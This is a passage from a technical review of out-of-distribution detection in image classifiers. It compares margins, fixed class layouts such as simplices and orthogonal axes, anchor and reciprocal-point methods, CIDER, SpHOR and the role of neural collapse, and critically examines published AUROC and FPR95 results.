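The results on everyday photographs are unsurprising because the network had trained on similar pictures as outlier examples. Detecting new diseases or tissue types is harder and probably matters more in a clinic. On those tests, MARVEL accepted at least 84% of the unknown images as known at the usual threshold. The skin figure is somewhat uncertain because the paper lists melanoma as both a known and an unknown class.

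These experiments do not isolate the effect of the margin either. Replacing an ordinary last layer with a cosine layer changed the average AUROC by between −0.6 and +1.3 points. Using three of the main classifiers instead of one raised the average AUROC on retinal images from about 86% to 91%, but this step introduced both the class-size margins and the averaging of several classifiers. A comparison with three classifiers that all use τ = 0 would show how much of the gain comes from the margins.

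## Placing the known classes in the output space

A margin sets how clearly an image must belong to its own class, but not where the classes go in the output space. In an ordinary classifier, each class's direction is its row of W, which is learned during training. A designer can instead choose the directions in advance and freeze them, so that the network only learns to send each image to the right one. Wider gaps between known classes are usually expected to improve detection because they leave more room for an unknown input to fall between them, as Kasarla, Burghouts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix*.

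### The widest possible spacing

Geometry limits how wide the gaps can be. Give each of the C classes a direction p_k of length 1, add the directions together, and square the length of the sum. Each direction multiplied by itself contributes 1, and each pair contributes its cosine twice. A squared length can't be negative, so

0 ≤ ‖p_1 + … + p_C‖² = C + 2 × (sum of the cosines over all pairs)

There are C(C − 1)/2 pairs, so the average cosine is at least −1/(C − 1). The closest pair has a cosine at or above the average, so no layout can have every pair below −1/(C − 1). A layout reaches this limit only if the directions sum to zero and every pair has the same cosine. The directions then form a regular simplex, which is two opposite points on a line, an equilateral triangle in a plane, or a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions. The simplex needs C − 1 dimensions, because the zero sum is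 the only linear relation among the C directions.

| Known classes | Dimensions needed | Widest equal spacing | Spacing in a plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 120° | 120° |
| 10 | 9 | 96.4° | 36° |
| 100 | 99 | 90.6° | 3.6° |
| 1,000 | 999 | 90.1° | 0.36° |

With ten or more classes, the best layout, a simplex, places classes at angles only slightly wider than right angles. Having too few dimensions reduces the separation far more, but a network with 512 features has plenty for most tasks. Ordinary training also tends towards a simplex if it runs long enough, so fixing the layout in advance may only produce it sooner.

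### Why empty space is not enough

Ten class directions occupy almost none of a 512-dimensional space. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√512, or 0.04, with any given class, an angle of about 87°. The share of directions within 45° of any of the ten classes is below 10⁻⁷⁰.

The trained network determines where an unknown input lands in the output space, and it has learned to map images with fur and snouts towards the husky direction. If unknown inputs landed at random instead, a detector would catch practically all of them, even with the ten classes crowded into a plane at 36° intervals. Assuming random landing therefore gives no reason to spread the classes out.

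Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the angle between each known or unknown image and its nearest class. Random directions would be about 60° further from the nearest class than known images are. In networks trained with cross-entropy, unknown images were only 12° further on average across five test sets, and unknown images from CIFAR-100, which are more similar to the known ones, were only 7° further. The unknown images mostly fell near the known classes, even though nearly all of the space was empty.

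### A fixed matrix before the softmax

Kasarla and colleagues build the simplex one class at a time. Two classes start at +1 and −1 on a line. For each new class, they add a dimension and place the class at 1 along it. They then shrink the existing layout and shift it in the negative direction along the new dimension, so that every class vector still has length 1 and the vectors still sum to zero. For three classes, this gives (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

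The network then outputs C − 1 numbers instead of C, and a fixed matrix turns them into logits by taking their dot product with each class direction. With three classes, outputs of 4 and 1 give logits of 4, −1.13 and −2.87. Training still uses softmax and cross-entropy.

The matrix improved classification, especially when some classes were rare. On CIFAR-10 with the smallest class cut to a hundredth the size of the largest, it raised a ResNet-32's accuracy from 57.0% to 69.7%. Letting training adjust the matrix lowered accuracy, which is the paper's reason for keeping it fixed. The comparison between fixed and adjustable matrices did not test detection of unknown inputs.

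A trainable layer between the 512 features and the fixed matrix can stretch and tilt the simplex, so the matrix does not fully determine the layout. Adding the same constant to all logits does not affect the softmax, so any ordinary last layer can be rewritten in this form with the same softmax probabilities. The matrix therefore changes how training proceeds but not which classifiers the network can represent.

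To test detection, Kasarla and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with and without the matrix. The table shows the change in each measure, in per cent.

| Unknown images | Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Maximum softmax probability | 71.4 → 75.6 | 84.0 → 83.0 |
| House numbers | Energy | 73.9 → 85.4 | 85.8 → 78.9 |
| House numbers | Mahalanobis distance | 90.5 → 91.5 | 44.0 → 35.9 |
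| Places365 | Maximum softmax probability | 73.5 → 73.5 | 82.9 → 83.1 |
| Places365 | Energy | 75.2 → 76.0 | 80.9 → 81.4 |
| Places365 | Mahalanobis distance | 67.9 → 69.3 | 88.8 → 89.2 |

Every figure improved on house numbers, where AUROC with the energy score rose by 11.5 points. On Places365 scenes, AUROC rose by at most 1.5 points and FPR95 got slightly worse with all three scores. The large gain therefore came on images that look nothing like the classes in CIFAR-100, although Kasarla and colleagues conclude that the matrix is most useful for near unknowns.

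Their open-set tests are a better guide to near unknowns, because some split a single dataset into known and unknown classes. The matrix raised AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Part of this gain may come from better classification of the known classes, which tends to go with better open-set detection.

### One axis per class

Zaeemzadeh, Bisagno and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Union of 1-Dimensional Subspaces*, fix the class directions at right angles to one another in the feature space itself. They train with the absolute value of the cosine between feature vectors and class directions, so a feature vector may point either way along its class's axis. After training, they find the line that best fits each class's features and score a new image by the angle between its feature vector and the nearest line.

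One argument for representing each known class as a line is that a random vector in a high-dimensional space has zero probability of lying exactly on a given line. The same is true of the network's output for a new image from a known class, such as a photograph of a husky. The detector therefore has to accept a cone around each line, and its success depends on whether the network maps unknown images into those cones.

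The cones were narrow, with about 98% of CIFAR-10 images falling within 2° of a line. The loss probably explains this, because the printed formula applies no scale to the cosines, so with ten classes even a perfectly aligned image gets a probability of only 0.23.

Zaeemzadeh and colleagues decide whether an image is inside a cone by running it through 50 slightly different versions of the network and counting how often the angle is small enough. Their ablation tests the effect of this sampling separately from the effect of the layout of the classes. The figures are AUROC in per cent, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and scaled-down TinyImageNet pictures as the unknown.

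| Network | One version | With sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| One line per class, directions learned | 95.6 | 96.8 |
| One line per class, frozen at right angles | 95.9 | 98.5 |

Freezing the axes at right angles added 0.3 points without sampling and 1.7 points with it. The gain may be larger with sampling because an unknown image can land inside a narrow cone in one version of the network but rarely in all of them. Both line-based networks were 0.6 points less accurate than the ordinary one.

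The method was less successful on videos of human actions, where the known and unknown classes came from the same collection. With the plain softmax score, the orthogonal layout raised AUROC from 66.0% to 68.3% on one collection and lowered it from 59.7% to 56.4% on the other. The full method reached 75.7% on the first and 61.9% on the second.

### Anchored points in logit space

An axis fixes only a direction. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, fix a point for each class in logit space. With three classes, the anchors are (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). If d_k is the distance from an image's logit vector to anchor k, and y is the correct class, the loss is

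log [1 + sum over j ≠ y of exp(d_y − d_j)] + 0.1 × d_y

The first term requires the image to be closer to its own anchor than to the others. The second term reduces its absolute distance to that anchor. Without the second term, an image could satisfy the loss while remaining far from every anchor.

At test time, Miller and colleagues compute a rejection score for each class, and the detector flags an image if even the smallest one is above a threshold:

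rejection score = d_k × (1 − s_k)

where s_k is the softmax of the negative distances. A husky with logits of 9, 1 and 0 is 1.4 from its anchor and at least 12.7 from the others, so its rejection score is about 0.00003. A fox with logits of 4, 3 and 1 is 6.8 from the husky anchor and 8.1 from the malamute anchor, and its rejection score is 1.5.

Miller and colleagues reason that an input far from all the anchors is more likely to be rejected, which limits open-space risk. But in some directions the rejection score rises very slowly with distance. An input with logits of 30, 0 and 0 is 20 units beyond the husky anchor, yet its rejection score is only 0.0004 because s_k is almost exactly 1. With a threshold of 1, the detector would accept such inputs for husky logits up to about 11,000.

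They also ran the most direct test of whether to fix the centres in advance, training the same network with fixed and with learned centres, using both their own loss and centre loss. They split each dataset into known and unknown classes. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Known data | Centre loss, learned | Centre loss, fixed | Class Anchor Clustering, learned | Class Anchor Clustering, fixed |
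|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| SVHN | 93.7 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3 | 78.6 | 79.1 | 80.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 73.8 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.2 |

Compared with learned centres, fixed centres made little difference on digits but gained up to 2.7 points on photographs of objects. Their advantage grew with the number of known classes, and training took about half as many epochs. Miller and colleagues explain that a learned centre shifts with the images in each batch, which gives a noisy signal when a class is varied or has few images per batch. The comparison for their own loss is slightly uneven, because the version with learned centres needed an extra cross-entropy term to train stably.

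The main result was an AUROC of 76.0% on TinyImageNet, 15 points above the best earlier method. A standard classifier with stronger training, scored by its maximum logit, later surpassed this with 83.0% on the same benchmark, according to a table in *SpHOR* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2025).

### Known classes on the rim

If unknown inputs tend to have short feature vectors, the known classes should go at the edge of the space and leave the middle free. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, train for this with "reciprocal points". The reciprocal point P_k of the husky class stands for everything that is not a husky, and an image counts as a husky if it is far from that point:

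z_k = ‖h − P_k‖² / m − h·P_k

where m is the number of features. A second term in the loss penalises an image if the first part of this formula, computed for its own class, exceeds a learned limit R. The classes push away from their reciprocal points until they reach the limit, so they end up around the rim.

For classification alone, the reciprocal point adds little. Expanding the square gives a term, ‖h‖²/m, that is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms form an ordinary linear layer whose weight vectors point away from the reciprocal points. The main changes are the limit R and the detection score, which is the largest z_k. This score keeps the ‖h‖²/m term, so features with a large norm directly make an image look known.

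This loss does not force unknown inputs into the middle. Chen and colleagues prove that a known image from any other class must also lie within R of the husky's reciprocal point, but their theorem doesn't cover unknown inputs. For those, they rely on the observation that networks respond weakly to unfamiliar images, although networks often respond strongly to near unknowns.

Even so, their results on near unknowns were good. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 86.3% to 89.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 90.6% to 93.2% on house numbers. Adding synthetic outlier examples raised these figures to 90.3% and 96.6%.

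The advantage of reciprocal points over the strong standard classifier largely disappeared on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, a harder test that uses photographs of birds, cars and aircraft. Its unknown inputs are species or models left out of training. Bahavan and colleagues reran reciprocal points on this benchmark with pre-trained networks and the standard classifier's training settings. On the harder unknown classes, reciprocal points and the standard classifier had AUROCs of 73.9% and 74.0% for birds, 76.4% and 76.6% for cars, and 74.6% and 73.7% for aircraft.

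### Learning to spread out

Training can also find the class positions while a separate loss pushes them apart. Ming and colleagues do this in a method called CIDER. A small extra network reduces each image's features to 128 numbers, which CIDER rescales to length 1. Each class has a prototype, a running average of its images' vectors, also rescaled to length 1. The compactness loss is cross-entropy on the cosines between image and prototypes, multiplied by 10. The dispersion loss is

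(1/C) × sum over i of log [average over j ≠ i of exp(10 p_i·p_j)]

The exponential gives the closest pairs the most weight. A pair with a cosine of 0.5 contributes 148 to the average, and a pair at right angles contributes 1.

The detector usually scores an image by its similarity to a nearby training image, such as the 300th nearest. Ming and colleagues compared CIDER with cross-entropy and with supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together images of the same class and pushes apart images of different classes. The last two columns show how much farther unknown images were from their nearest class than known images were.

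| Training on CIFAR-10 | Angle between classes | Image to own class | Extra angle, CIFAR-100 | Extra angle, five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 7.1° | 12.0° |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 23.9° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 31.4° | 42.5° |

CIDER brought the classes within 9° of the simplex limit and moved unknown images well away from them. But with the Mahalanobis distance as the score, its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 97.26%, slightly below the 97.38% for supervised contrastive loss. On textures, AUROC fell from 98.4% to 96.9% even though the extra angle grew from 33.5° to 39.6°, so a larger average gap again did not produce a better ranking.

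On CIFAR-100, with the nearest-neighbour score, CIDER had an FPR95 of 46.9%, compared with 60.2% for supervised contrastive loss, and an average AUROC of 87.7%, compared with 86.1%. Ming and colleagues also trained with and without the dispersion loss to isolate the effect of spreading the classes out. The figures for that comparison are AUROC in per cent, and LSUN, iSUN and Places365 are all sets of scenes.

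| Loss | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | House numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness only | 79.6 | 85.8 | 84.5 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 85.7 |
| Compactness and dispersion | 73.4 | 96.3 | 83.0 | 90.4 | 95.2 | 87.7 |

They conclude that dispersion is the key to strong detection. The average rises by two points, but only because of LSUN. Over the other four sets, it falls by 0.2 points. Places365 may be a poor test because CIFAR-100 has classes such as forest, mountain, sea and house, so a detector that accepts a photograph of a forest would be marked wrong. That can't explain the whole pattern, though, since results on the three scene datasets moved in different directions.

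### Right angles instead of a simplex

Bahavan and colleagues prefer to place classes at right angles rather than in a simplex. A negative cosine between two classes means that evidence for one counts as evidence against the other, so the two still depend on a shared feature. They want each class to have its own features, which should make the network less likely to mistake an unknown input for a known class. Their loss therefore penalises the squared cosine between label vectors, which discourages negative values as well as positive ones. With 100 classes, the angles between classes in the two arrangements differ by only 0.6°, so the choice should have little effect by itself.

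SpHOR first learns the features and the label vectors together. This stage also uses label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the wrong classes, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images with blended labels. The second stage discards the label vectors, freezes the features and trains an ordinary linear classifier on them without rescaling their length.

On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, Bahavan and colleagues report improvements of up to 5.2% in AUROC and up to 5.1% in the open-set classification rate, which counts a known image as correct only if the system both accepts it and assigns it to the right class. The table shows AUROC, in per cent, on the harder unknown classes for pre-trained networks scored by maximum logit.

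| Method | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier with mixup | 78.0 | 82.4 | 75.3 |
| SpHOR without the orthogonality term | 83.6 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| SpHOR | 83.3 | 83.1 | 81.1 |

SpHOR beat the standard classifier on all three datasets, but its orthogonality term slightly lowered AUROC on each. In networks trained from scratch, however, the term raised AUROC by 2.3 points for birds and 0.3 for cars but lowered it by 1.1 for aircraft. On TinyImageNet, the term widened the average angle between classes from 74° to 83° and raised AUROC by 0.3 points.

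Mixup and label smoothing mattered more, together raising the average AUROC from 79.4% to 83.2% on the harder unknown classes and from 86.9% to 93.0% on the easier ones. Mixup may help because blending images of two birds gives the network training examples that belong between the classes, whereas a layout only leaves those gaps open.

### Detectors that did worse with more separation

Lu, D'Ascenzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Class Separation is not what you need*, found a case where separation did harm. Their detector is a network trained on pairs of ImageNet-1K images to predict whether both show the same class, and then frozen. An engineer supplies some images of each known class, and the system averages their features into one prototype per class. It compares each new image with every prototype, applies a softmax to the similarities, and uses the largest value as the detection score.

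The two groups that this network separates in training are "same" pairs and "different" pairs. Huskies and cats are not groups in this space at all. Lu and colleagues measured the separation of the two kinds of pair by

R² = 1 − (average distance within a group / average distance over all pairs of points)

using cosine distance. If points in the same group are on average 0.1 apart and all points are on average 0.5 apart, R² is 0.8.

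They trained the network with several losses and settings and plotted R² against AUROC, averaged over four test sets. Higher separation generally went with worse detection. To control the separation, they used a hinge loss on the network's single output σ:

loss = max(0, δ − lσ)

where l is 1 for a "same" pair and −1 for a "different" pair. They set the margin δ to just 0.01. As with other margins on raw outputs, δ does not fix the angles directly, but in their experiments lower values did go with lower R² and better detection. The trend had a limit, because with too little separation the features no longer distinguished the two kinds of pair well.

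The hinge loss brought little practical gain. Compared with the original loss, it raised average AUROC from 69.9% to 71.1% when the known examples and test images had the same style, but lowered it from 64.9% to 64.1% when the styles differed, as with photographs and sketches. A simple nearest-neighbour search on the features of a pre-trained network reached 76.4% in the first setting and 64.2% in the second, though it needed thousands of comparisons per image instead of 25.

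The result does not directly contradict CIDER or SpHOR, because they spread out the same classes they later have to recognise, while Lu and colleagues' network has to handle classes supplied after training. Strong separation on one task can discard details that another task needs. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work that found this trade-off in ordinary ImageNet classifiers. It also fits Li and colleagues' experiment, in which a network trained without dogs produced much the same features for dogs and cats. The warning therefore applies most when an engineer adds known classes to a pre-trained network without retraining it. For a classifier trained on its own known classes, it is a reason to test a wider layout on near unknowns, where lost detail would do the most damage.

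## Whether training leaves the spare dimensions usable

A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so ten known classes leave 2,039 dimensions spare. A detector can use these only if unknown inputs produce a response there. Training may have removed that response, since the spare dimensions don't help classify known inputs.

### Neural collapse

Long training pushes a classifier towards a state that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 and named neural collapse. It has four properties:

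1. The features of each class shrink to a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, form a regular simplex.
3. Each class's row of W points in the same direction as its class mean.
4. The classifier picks the class whose mean is nearest.

Real networks approach this state without quite reaching it. Researchers usually track the first property with

NC1 = trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

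where Σ_W describes how features vary within classes and Σ_B how the class means vary around their centre. The ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B only in the directions where the class means differ. A lower NC1 means stronger collapse. NC1 leaves out the spare dimensions entirely, because Σ_B⁺ is zero there. If all huskies agreed in the nine class dimensions but varied widely in the other 2,039, NC1 would count them as fully collapsed.

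To see what collapse means for detection, subtract the common centre from a feature vector and split the rest into two parts at right angles:

h − centre = class part + spare part

Under complete collapse, the spare part of every training image is zero, and the third property makes the logits depend only on the class part. A fox whose class part equals the average husky's therefore has the same logits as the husky, and none of the three logit scores can flag it. If the fox's spare part has length 2, a distance score can flag it, because the fox is 2 away from the nearest class mean while the training huskies are at 0. If its spare part is also zero, no score computed from these features can distinguish it from a husky.

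The four properties don't determine which of these happens, because they describe only known classes. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect the second. Suppose a linear network has to separate two classes that differ along one direction, and everything else about the input is unrelated to the class. Weight decay penalizes every nonzero weight, so weights that respond to the other directions add to the penalty without helping to separate the classes. The best network has no such weights, so an input that differs from a known input only in those other directions produces the same features.

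The early filters of a deep network respond to edges and textures that occur in many kinds of images, so a filter that helps to recognise fur will also respond to a carpet. How much of that response reaches the last layer has to be measured.

### Evidence that collapse helps

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of one VGG17, an older image classifier, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. For each layer they measured neural collapse (NC1), how well the layer detected images from four other datasets, and how well a small classifier trained on its features could learn those datasets' classes. Layers with stronger collapse tended to be better at detection (correlation 0.77) and worse at transfer (−0.60).

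Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) had already compared whole networks trained with different losses in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* Losses that separated the ImageNet classes more widely gave higher accuracy on ImageNet, but their fixed features were less useful for other tasks. An engineer who wants to flag new classes and later learn them therefore seems to need two different kinds of features.

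Harun and colleagues provide both in one network. The encoder, which is the lower part, keeps its features spread out, and an extra block above it, called the projector, collapses them. A classifier on top of the projector produces the logits for the energy score, and the encoder's features are used to learn new classes.

To spread out the encoder's features, they add an entropy term to the loss. A distribution's entropy falls towards minus infinity as its classes shrink to points, so rewarding entropy works against collapse. They estimate it from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour in the batch, after scaling all features to length 1:

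entropy loss = −average over images of log (distance to nearest neighbour)

Two images each add 2.3 to the loss if they are 0.1 apart and nothing if they are 1 apart. This loss is weighted at 0.05 relative to cross-entropy. The encoder uses group normalisation, which rescales each image's activations separately, because the usual batch normalisation relies on averages over known images.

The projector has two layers with frozen weights set to a simplex, and it scales its output to length 1. The table compares the two parts with a standard network of each type. Errors and FPR95 are percentages averaged over eight datasets, and the last column is the small classifier's error on new classes.

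| Network | Features | NC1 | FPR95 | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Standard | 0.77 | 94.9 | 49.5 |
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 87.6 | 41.9 |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 65.1 | 66.4 |
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 1.11 | 97.4 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 86.2 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| ViT-Tiny | Standard | 2.47 | 90.2 | 52.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 90.9 | 52.6 |
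| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 83.2 | 63.5 |

As intended, the projector was better at detecting unknown inputs and the encoder was better at transfer in every network. Classification error was less than one point higher than in the standard networks.

The 30-point improvement over the standard VGG17 is measured against a weak baseline. A detector that scored inputs at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the standard VGG17 detects almost nothing and the standard ResNet-18 does worse than chance. Ordinary ImageNet networks with the same energy score do far better on the benchmarks described earlier. The test sets are also a problem, since one consists of pet photographs that include boxers and Chihuahuas, which are among the 100 known classes. On aircraft, the full design still accepted 99% of the images as known.

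The evidence that collapse itself is responsible is weaker still. The correlation of 0.77 compares layers at different depths, and deeper layers are both more collapsed and better at telling the classes apart for other reasons. In the table, the encoder of the VGG17 is less collapsed than the standard network and yet detects better. A fairer test is to hold the depth fixed and compare versions of the same design. Harun and colleagues trained enough of these to do so, all with VGG17 and measured at the projector:

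| Version | NC1 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier also frozen as a simplex | 0.09 | 69.5% |
| No entropy loss | 0.26 | 67.5% |
| Projector twice as wide | 0.32 | 69.7% |
| Batch normalisation | 0.37 | 69.5% |
| Projector with one layer | 0.38 | 87.4% |
| Full design | 0.39 | 65.1% |
| Entropy loss doubled | 0.43 | 65.9% |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 0.47 | 71.8% |
| Trainable projector | 0.50 | 74.0% |
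| Output not scaled to length 1 | 0.58 | 68.9% |

FPR95 doesn't clearly rise down the table, as it should if collapse drove detection. The correlation between NC1 and FPR95 is only 0.07, or about 0.2 without the one-layer projector. The most collapsed version is also 4 points worse than the full design. Freezing the projector and normalising its output seem to help, but NC1 doesn't explain how much.

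### Evidence that collapse harms

Yang and colleagues study networks trained on images from a single visual domain, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. The features that identify an image as a microscope slide are shared by all the classes, so cross-entropy does not encourage the network to represent them. The network may then fail to detect an image from outside the domain, such as a picture of a house number.

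They measure how many dimensions the known features fill by their effective rank. Take the variance of the features along each of its principal directions, and divide by the total to get shares p_1, p_2 and so on. Then

effective rank = exp(−sum of p_i log p_i)

Two directions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give an effective rank of 1.4, because the second direction adds little. A fully collapsed ten-class network has nine directions with equal shares, so its effective rank is 9 whether it has 512 features or 2,048.

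The eight benchmarks cover colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, yoga poses, waste and rocks. About a third of the classes in each are left out of training to serve as near unknowns. The last column is for the remedy described below.

| Known data | Known classes | Share of variance within classes | Effective rank, cross-entropy | Effective rank, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
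| Colon tissue | 6 | 1% | 5.2 | 12.1 |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 7% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| Satellite images | 7 | 7% | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Clothing | 7 | 3% | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Food | 67 | 2% | 65.3 | 117.1 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 65% | 4.5 | 47.0 |
| Waste | 6 | 77% | 79.0 | 64.9 |
| Rocks | 5 | 90% | 307.9 | 389.3 |

On six of the eight datasets, the effective rank of a ResNet-50's features is close to the number of classes. Waste and rocks are the exceptions, which Yang and colleagues attribute to how much the images within each class differ. A low effective rank does not imply neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink to a point. On yoga, the effective rank is low, but two-thirds of the variance lies within classes.

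A detector can still work well when effective rank is low, because effective rank describes only known inputs. A detector that uses the spare dimensions benefits when known inputs stay out of them, but detection gets worse if unknown inputs stay out too.

Their main theorem makes that assumption. It concerns the nearest-neighbour score, an input's distance to one of the closest training examples. If unknown inputs resemble known ones in the class subspace, and both have only small components in the spare dimensions, their scores have nearly the same distribution. A companion result covers the softmax and energy scores, which depend on the last layer and so barely change with those components.

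Nearest-neighbour scores can have "nearly the same distribution" for known and unknown inputs and still detect the unknown ones well. Suppose every known input is at distance 0 from its nearest training example and every unknown input is at 0.1. The difference is small, but every unknown input is farther away than every known one, so AUROC is 100%. The difference of 0.1 also exceeds the printed bound, which uses the squared length of the spare part and allows only 0.04. The first step of the proof supports a looser bound that grows with the length rather than its square.

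We can conclude even less from the theorem about the Mahalanobis distance. This score divides each squared deviation by the variance of known inputs in that direction plus a small constant, which prevents division by zero. If known inputs don't vary in the spare dimensions and the constant is 0.001, a component of length 0.1 in those dimensions adds 10 to the squared distance.

Yang and colleagues also measured the spare dimensions directly. With cross-entropy training, the average energy (squared length) in these dimensions was higher for unknown inputs than for known ones in 38 of 40 comparisons, five for each benchmark. So these networks still responded to unfamiliar inputs. The averages don't show how much the two groups overlap, but the detection results suggest that some signal remains even in severe cases.

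Their FPR95 counts known inputs wrongly flagged as unknown, the opposite convention to most of the earlier tables. On colon tissue, with images from other domains as the unknowns, the rate was 71% for the energy score but 13% for the Mahalanobis distance. On clothing and satellite images, which also have effective ranks below 10, the Mahalanobis distance gave 6% and 14%. All three Mahalanobis rates are better than the average of 26% over the eight benchmarks, which is evidence against the idea that a low rank by itself ruins detection.

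Another comparison in the same paper gives the best evidence of harm. DINOv2 is a vision transformer pre-trained without labels on a very broad collection of images. When its weights were frozen, the Mahalanobis distance on its features detected images from other domains almost perfectly and mistakenly flagged only 1.1% of known inputs. Ordinary training on a single domain removed much of the features' information about other domains, and the share of known inputs flagged by mistake rose to 22.3%.

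The same training also helped detect unseen classes from the known domain. On this task, the frozen model wrongly flagged an average of 81.2% of known inputs, and all of them on colon tissue. Training reduced the average to 68.3%. A general model can distinguish a satellite photograph from a tissue slide, but it may not distinguish well between two types of tissue.

### Copying what a general model sees

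Yang and colleagues' remedy is to train an ordinary network with the frozen DINOv2 as a teacher. For each training image, they take the teacher's features, subtract their overall mean and remove the directions in which the teacher's class means differ. The residual describes style, texture and other variation unrelated to the class. A small extra block on the student network has to predict the direction of this residual from the student's own features:

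loss = cross-entropy + [1 − cosine (prediction, teacher's residual)]

The extra block and the teacher are needed only during training, so the finished network takes no more compute to run. The method also needs no outlier examples.

The table gives their version of FPR95 for a ResNet-50, in per cent, averaged over the eight benchmarks. The ViM score adds a measure of the spare part to the logits.

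| Score | Other domains, cross-entropy | Other domains, with teacher | New classes, cross-entropy | New classes, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.6 | 13.9 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
| ViM | 26.4 | 15.7 | 70.1 | 60.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 35.0 | 22.7 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Energy | 52.7 | 41.7 | 73.9 | 67.5 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 51.3 | 42.2 | 73.0 | 66.7 |

On other domains, the three scores that use distances or the spare part improved by 11 to 12 points. (The abstract gives 12.87 points for the nearest-neighbour score, but the averages in the paper's table differ by 12.27.) Classification accuracy rose on five benchmarks, by as much as 7.7 points on rocks, and fell noticeably only on yoga poses, by 4.1 points. Detecting new classes remains hard. Catching 95% of them still means flagging more than half of the known inputs, and Yang and colleagues call the problem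 largely unsolved.

The student may have learned better features from a teacher trained on a far larger set of images, so the gains don't show that restoring the rank helped. On waste, the average effective rank fell from 79.0 to 64.9.

The results for a DINOv2 student are harder to explain. Fine-tuning had raised its figure from 1.1% to 22.3%, and adding the teacher only lowered it to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher helps little when it has the same starting point as the student. That may be so, but the student had clearly lost something that the teacher still had. Comparing this result with that of a loss that raises the rank without a teacher, such as the entropy loss above, would help to test this explanation.

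### A paper cited for both conclusions

Both sides cite work by Haas and colleagues on scaling features to length 1 during training. Harun and colleagues cite it as evidence that this scaling causes collapse and that collapse improves detection. Yang and colleagues say the work found that features close to collapse harm detection and that the scaling partly repairs the damage.

The preprint *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) mostly fits the first description. It trained networks on CIFAR-10 and scored images by how probable their features were under a Gaussian fitted to each class. After 60 epochs, NC1 was 0.17 with normalisation and 2.69 without. The table shows AUROC in per cent for a ResNet-18, averaged over 15 runs.

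| Training | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not normalised, 60 epochs | 91.2 | 82.4 | 84.1 |
| Not normalised, 350 epochs | 91.5 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| Normalised, 60 epochs | 93.8 | 88.1 | 90.4 |

Normalisation gave slightly better detection in about a sixth of the training time. It also made the results more consistent. The worst of the 15 runs on house numbers reached 92.4% with normalisation, against 87.7% for the long training without it. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) confirms the effect on collapse in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, which collapsed further and fitted the training images sooner when normalised.

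But faster training could explain both the faster collapse and the better detection. Over 350 epochs without normalisation, detection improved as the class means approached a simplex, and AUROC had a correlation of −0.89 with their distance from it. However, the correlation disappeared after epoch 150, and nearly everything about a network improves early in training.

A more direct experiment replaced cross-entropy at epoch 50 with a loss made up of the collapse measures themselves. AUROC rose by 3.8 points within two epochs, compared with 0.8 for networks that stayed on cross-entropy. After about five epochs, AUROC began to fall in nearly all the networks, although they continued to collapse.

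To find out what went wrong, Haas, Yolland and Rabus counted how many unknown images ranked among the 10,000 highest scores, a cutoff equal to the number of known images in the test. They report the results in *New Research Cuts AI Training Time Without Sacrificing Accuracy*, a reprint of the experiments from the final version. The count grew by more than 500 within 20 epochs of training directly on collapse, as unknown images moved into the class clusters along with the known ones. With cross-entropy and normalised features, 90 extra epochs added only 54.

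Collapse therefore helped up to a point, beyond which it did harm. That point varied between networks, and Haas and colleagues could not predict a network's best AUROC from its collapse measures. They recommend short training when the features are normalised.

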